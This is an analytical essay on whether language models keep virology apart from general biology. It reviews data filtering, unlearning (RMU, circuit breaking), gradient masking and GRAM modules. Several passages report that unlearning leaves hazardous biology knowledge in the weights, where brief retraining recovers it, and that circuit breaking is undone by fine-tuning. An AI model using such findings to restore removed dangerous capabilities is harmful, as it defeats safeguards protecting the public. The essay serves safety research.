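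The exam categories included biology, chemistry and health, but the losses in the table are averages over 16 categories, so biology could have lost more or less than the average. The topic comparison doesn't help with virology either, because WebOrganizer's topics are too broad. The result closest to virology is a group of tokens that used similar experts and corresponded to health, medicine and wellness.

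The table also shows that keeping a quarter of the experts preserves a subject. Those experts are therefore nearly sufficient for the subject, but they may not be dedicated to it, because other subjects may use them too. If each of 16 categories keeps 32 of 128 experts, the average expert belongs to four categories' sets, and biology and chemistry could share most of theirs. Checking whether biology has experts of its own would require removing its set and testing the other subjects.

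Wang and colleagues also applied the rule late, taking an ordinary model already trained on a trillion tokens and training it on 50 billion more with document pools. This model scored 42.3 on MMLU with all its experts and 38.8 with a quarter of them, a loss of 3.5 points. The model that had used pools from the start lost 1.4 points. Changing the rule for the last 5% of training therefore produced much of the separation, though not all of it.

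Smaller changes to training can also affect whether experts specialize by subject. Developers usually add a penalty that stops the router from sending most tokens to a few experts. If they calculate it over only a few documents at a time, it pushes the tokens of each document towards many different experts, which works against this specialization. Wang and colleagues found that EMO trained more stably when they calculated the penalty over a larger and more varied set of documents.

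Some developers replace the penalty with a small adjustment to each expert's score, which balances the load without directly training the router to do so. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) compared the two methods in a billion-parameter model and found that the penalty made the experts' routing weights nearly three times more similar. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) measured how much the choice of expert depends on the domain, using equal amounts of text from seven domains. Methods that adjust scores produced a stronger link between domain and expert than the other methods and balanced the load better.

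Wang and colleagues' two models learned from text with the same phi coefficients and the same empty cells, so a prediction about experts based on co-occurrence has to specify the training rule. With document pools, the relevant counts are for whole documents, because a paragraph on viruses must share its pool with the rest of its document. If virology almost never appears in a document without biology, this rule puts little pressure on the router to form a separate pool for virology. With ordinary routing, even perfect counts may not help much in predicting which experts a subject will use.

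## What removing one domain does to its neighbours

If virology and biology share units, removing virology from a network should also damage its knowledge of biology. Researchers have removed whole subjects from language models in several ways, mostly to make the models safer, and their results bear on this prediction. But a lower biology score doesn't always come from shared units, because text about viruses also teaches biology. A lesson on how a virus enters a cell explains what a cell membrane is, so a model trained without that lesson has one fewer explanation of membranes to learn from.

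The cause of damage to neighbouring domains depends on how a domain is removed. When neurons are silenced in a trained model, the damage comes from losing those neurons, since the model has already learned from all the text. Filtering text before training leaves the network with all its units, so the missing text causes the damage. Gradient routing, which lets chosen text update only chosen parameters, can do both kinds of damage, because the virology text never trained the rest of the network and the units it did train have been removed.

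A filtered model is therefore the natural control for gradient routing. Suppose a model trained on everything scores 60% on a biology exam and 60% on a law exam. A model trained without the virology text scores 57% and 60%, and a model with its virology units removed scores 50% and 58%. Of the ten points lost on biology, about three are explained by the missing text, and about two are probably damage the method does to any subject, since the law score also fell by two. The other five are evidence of shared units, provided the biology exam has no questions about viruses.

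### Filtering and the cost of lost text

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on potentially dangerous biology, much of it virology. Their strong filter drops any document that contains at least two of 6,178 keywords taken from research papers. It removed 8.4% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a short final phase on more selective text. Their weak filter differs only in the final phase, where a trained classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept about half.

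O'Brien and colleagues did not measure either filter on the real training text, where the keyword list's precision was probably much lower than the 44% given earlier. In another run, the classifier removed only documents it scored above 0.5 out of 1, which made up 0.94% of the main text. If that is close to the true share of on-target text, only about one in nine of the documents the strong filter removed was on target.

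The filtering errors affect neighbouring domains. Even the weak filter removed a report on oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, and a paper on immune cells in transplanted lungs. The first two are about a virus only under the loose definition and contain no biology. The third is a biology paper that doesn't involve viruses. The keyword list itself includes "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". A model trained on the filtered text therefore misses some ordinary biology as well as the virology.

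The table gives the share of questions that each model answered correctly. The first two rows come from WMDP-Bio, a test of biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. In the second row, the model scored each answer separately, so it couldn't compare the options. Random guessing would give 25% in every row.

| Accuracy (%) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
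| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP-Bio, answers scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |

Filtering removed most of the targeted knowledge with little effect on the overall MMLU score, but that score is not very sensitive to losses in biology. High-school and college biology are two of MMLU's 57 subjects. If every subject counted equally, a fall of 20 points in both would lower the average by only 0.7 points. O'Brien and colleagues also scored these two subjects separately, as harmless knowledge that a filter should preserve. They describe the effects on general abilities as minor, but they report no apparent net loss only for abilities outside biology.

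Small differences between these models may be noise. The weakly filtered model scored 54% on a test of guessing the last word of a passage, compared with 47% for the unfiltered one, and there is no obvious reason why removing virology would help with that.

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in view. The filtered models did well with the abstract, so they could still work out answers from a technical passage about pathogens even though they lacked the facts themselves. This fits the earlier suggestion that a network may store facts about viruses separately but process them with components it also uses for the rest of biology. It doesn't prove it, because finding an answer in a passage may require little knowledge of biology.

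### Unlearning

Unlearning methods train a finished model further so that it performs badly on a chosen subject. The best known is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024 in the same paper as the WMDP exam. RMU pushes one layer's activations on dangerous text towards a random direction, and penalises any change from the original activations on ordinary text.

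After the removal, MMLU scores in college biology and college computer science stayed close to their original level, but scores in virology and computer security fell sharply, even though most of the questions in those two subjects are introductory. Li and colleagues counted these drops as a fault, because the method had removed harmless knowledge too.

After RMU, virology collapsed and biology survived, which is evidence that the model represents virology differently from general biology. Separate units for virology would explain this result, but a distinct direction in the activations would explain it equally well. RMU changes weights that every subject uses, without looking for units that serve virology, until text resembling the dangerous examples produces scrambled activations. What survives therefore depends on which texts have similar activations and which texts the penalty protects.

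Later work showed that the knowledge was still in the weights. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used RMU to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, then trained it on biology again. It recovered its original performance after 13 million tokens of biology, while a model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million.

Other unlearning methods have the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text, and found that further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid it. Circuit breaking also stopped models from answering questions about dangerous biology even when the prompt contained the answer, which the filtered models could do. The method had stopped models from processing such text but left the facts in place. Damage to neighbouring subjects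 after unlearning is therefore weak evidence about where a network stores a subject.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues developed a form of gradient routing called selective gradient masking. They trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in each layer for biology. Wikipedia's own classifier supplied the labels, with one topic per article, and biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. Training treated articles in three ways:

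- Biology articles ran through the whole network but updated only the reserved units.
- A random tenth of the other articles ran with the reserved units switched off.
- The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual.

After training, they set the reserved units to zero. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another that also left out articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment (the strict filter).

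The results are compute penalties. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 38% less training.

| Compute penalty (%) | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95 | 96 | 99 |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7 | 67 | 38 |
| Culture, geography, history | −10 | −15 | 5 |

The weak filter's 7% is the clearest measurement so far of how removing text affects neighbouring domains. The model trained with that filter was given every article on medicine, chemistry and the environment, but was still slightly worse at them because it was given none on biology. The 7% probably understates the effect, because all the models trained for the same number of steps and the filtered ones therefore trained on more of everything else. That is also why their penalties on general text are negative.

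With gradient masking, the penalty was 31 points higher than with the weak filter on the neighbouring subjects and 15 points higher on general text. The increase on general text reflects the method's general damage to the model and the smaller amount of other text. Subtracting it leaves about 16 points of damage specific to biology's neighbours. This is a rough estimate because penalties aren't strictly additive, but shared units would produce a difference in this direction.

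The 16 points could also come from the biology in medical articles. An article on diabetes, for example, is labelled as medicine but contains a good deal of biology. Most such articles trained the whole network, so what it learned about cells from them could have been stored in the reserved units and lost when those were removed. The medical test articles contain biology too, so even a perfect removal should make the model worse at predicting them. Shilov and colleagues favour this explanation and count it as a strength of the method, since the model learned less biology from medical articles than the weakly filtered model did. One could test the two explanations by checking which words in the medical articles became harder to predict. If they were mostly words like "enzyme", the method removed biology wherever it appeared, but if words like "dosage" and "surgeon" became harder to predict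 by as much, the units were also used for medicine.

The 38% is harder to interpret because the model was already poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%, before the reserved units were removed. There were few reserved units, and the rest of the network couldn't learn from biology articles. Most of the gap in the model's knowledge therefore came from restricted training, as with a filter. Some of the damage to medicine and chemistry may also have been there before the removal.

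Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser version with more reserved neurons, in which biology articles could update some shared parameters. Its biology penalty was 30% before removal and 88% after, and its penalty on the neighbouring subjects was only 3% before removal. This version is a better test of sharing because it had much more biology to remove. The change in the medicine and chemistry scores at removal would be the informative measure.

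### Modules for virology and three other domains

In GRAM, a method from Roland and colleagues, each layer has a large core that is always active and a small module for each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Their main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model in which each module was a tenth as wide as the core. A batch of virology papers ran through the core and the virology module. It always updated the module but updated the rest of the network only half the time, so the rest of the network was only partly shielded from virology training.

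They report a compute ratio, which is similar to the penalty above except that higher is better. A ratio of 0.69 means that the model does as well as an ordinary model did 69% of the way through its training. With the virology module on, the main model's ratio on virology papers was about 0.98. As they gradually turned the module down, that ratio fell steadily, while the ratio on general text stayed close to 1. The table also includes results from smaller models.

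| GRAM model | General text | Domains kept | Domains removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories, 26 million parameters | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Four domains above, 200 million | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.69 |
| Same domains, 400 million, half the labels missing | 0.96 | Not tested | 0.60 |

In the stories, where the "domains" were topics such as alien encounters, separately filtered models scored 0.96, 0.96 and 0.78, nearly the same as GRAM.

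The scores in the last column are far from zero. Without its module, the 200-million-parameter model still predicted papers in the removed domains as well as an ordinary model did more than two thirds of the way through training. Grammar, scientific style and general knowledge evidently help a great deal in predicting a virology paper, and all of these stay in the core. In Roland and colleagues' sample sentence about a herpes virus, the loss rose on terms such as "latency" and "viral" but hardly at all on the words between them.

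Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the scores on removed domains fell as the models grew. They think this is because small models learn mostly general language, which they can get from any text, while large ones also learn facts that only the specialist papers contain. If so, experiments on small models will underestimate how much of a domain a network can keep separate. They trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and they regard the 5-billion-parameter model's score on retained virology as anomalous because they had changed a detail of the training.

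### What the GRAM experiment leaves out

In these results, general biology, virology's nearest neighbour, is scored only as part of the general text, which also includes code, history lessons and physics papers. If biology made up 2% of that text and the loss on it rose by 5%, the average loss would rise by only 0.1%. The domains scored separately are nuclear physics, cybersecurity and Lisp, which are not expected to share much with virology. A stable score on general text is therefore good evidence that removing virology doesn't harm the model as a whole, but very weak evidence about the effect on biology.

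The choice of sources also makes virology easier to separate. The virology text consists of papers from Europe PMC, an archive of biomedical research, while most of the general text is educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu. The labels apply to whole datasets, so training never required the network to separate a paragraph about viruses from a paragraph about cells on the same web page.

Roland and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They added general papers from arXiv, an archive used mainly in physics, mathematics and computing, so that the modules wouldn't simply learn what a paper looks like. This is a good control for cybersecurity, whose papers also come from arXiv. It works less well for virology, because few of the general papers are biomedical. In this training set, virology and biomedical research writing are almost the same domain, and the virology module may have learned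 both. Testing the model on biomedical papers about broken bones, with the module on and off, would show how much of what the module learned is specific to viruses.

The general text surely contains virology too. Roland and colleagues' appendices list the sources and token counts of every dataset but report no check for virology in the web pages, which total 13.4 billion tokens. If one token in a thousand came from text about viruses, that would be 13.4 million tokens, about a third of the 40 million in the virology set. At one in a hundred, the web pages would contain more than three times as much virology as the set. Training treated all of it as general text, so whatever the model learned from it went mostly into the core and stayed there when the module was removed.

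The module therefore holds something closer to what research papers on viruses add to an educated person's knowledge of them. That may be the right thing to remove for a company worried about dangerous expertise. It also makes virology easier to separate from biology, because the module never held the elementary virology that overlaps most with elementary biology.

### Separation that training imposes

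Gradient masking and GRAM both prepare a network for removal during training. Masking switches off the biology units for a sample of other articles, and GRAM runs most batches of general text without any module. The rest of the network learns to work without the units to be removed, which is partly why removing them does little damage to general text.

In an experiment on the children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often a randomly chosen module was active while the model processed general text. After all the modules were removed, the model scored 0.98 on general text if no module had ever been active on it, and 0.79 if one always had been. The stories and their topics were the same in both cases. Removing a module can evidently lower performance on a neighbouring domain because the network has come to depend on that module being active, whether or not the subjects have anything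 in common.

They also varied how often text from the special topics could update the core. The score on removed topics was 0.69 when it never could and 0.89 when it always could, and a little further training on those topics raised the latter to 0.97. With constant updates, each topic still had its own module and the model still used it, but the core learned most of the material too. This setting is the closest these experiments come to ordinary training, and the result suggests that giving a subject its own module doesn't confine it to that module. Specialist facts might spread less than the children's stories used here, which are much alike.

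However, once labels have started to separate domains, the separation seems to continue without them. In the 400-million-parameter GRAM model, half the text had no label and could update every parameter. Removing the modules still brought the removed domains down to 0.60, compared with 0.85 for a filter that missed the same unlabelled text. Shilov and colleagues found a possible reason in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with units reserved for Spanish. Unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the reserved units, although the training rule didn't require this. In a related run, the rest of the network learned only as much from 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish as it would normally learn from about one million.

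Languages are the easiest domains to separate, as the contrast between languages and school subjects in Armstrong and colleagues' damage matrix showed, so the effect may be much weaker for virology within biology. Still, it raises the possibility that a network needs only a push to keep two domains apart. That push doesn't have to come from subject labels, since EMO's document pools produced topic groups without them. One could test this by labelling virology only for the first tenth of training. If new facts about viruses were still stored almost entirely in the virology module at the end, the text itself would be mostly responsible for the separation.

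None of these methods shows whether an ordinary network separates virology from biology on its own. The models that O'Brien and colleagues released would allow a direct test, because the filtered and unfiltered versions have the same design. A researcher could run the silencing test from the first section on the unfiltered model. The filtered model's score on the same biology questions would show how much biology a network loses when virology text is left out of its training, though it would overstate that loss because the filter also removed ordinary biology. If silencing lowered the unfiltered model's virology score to the filtered model's level but barely changed its biology score, the network would have separate units for virology that nobody had assigned.
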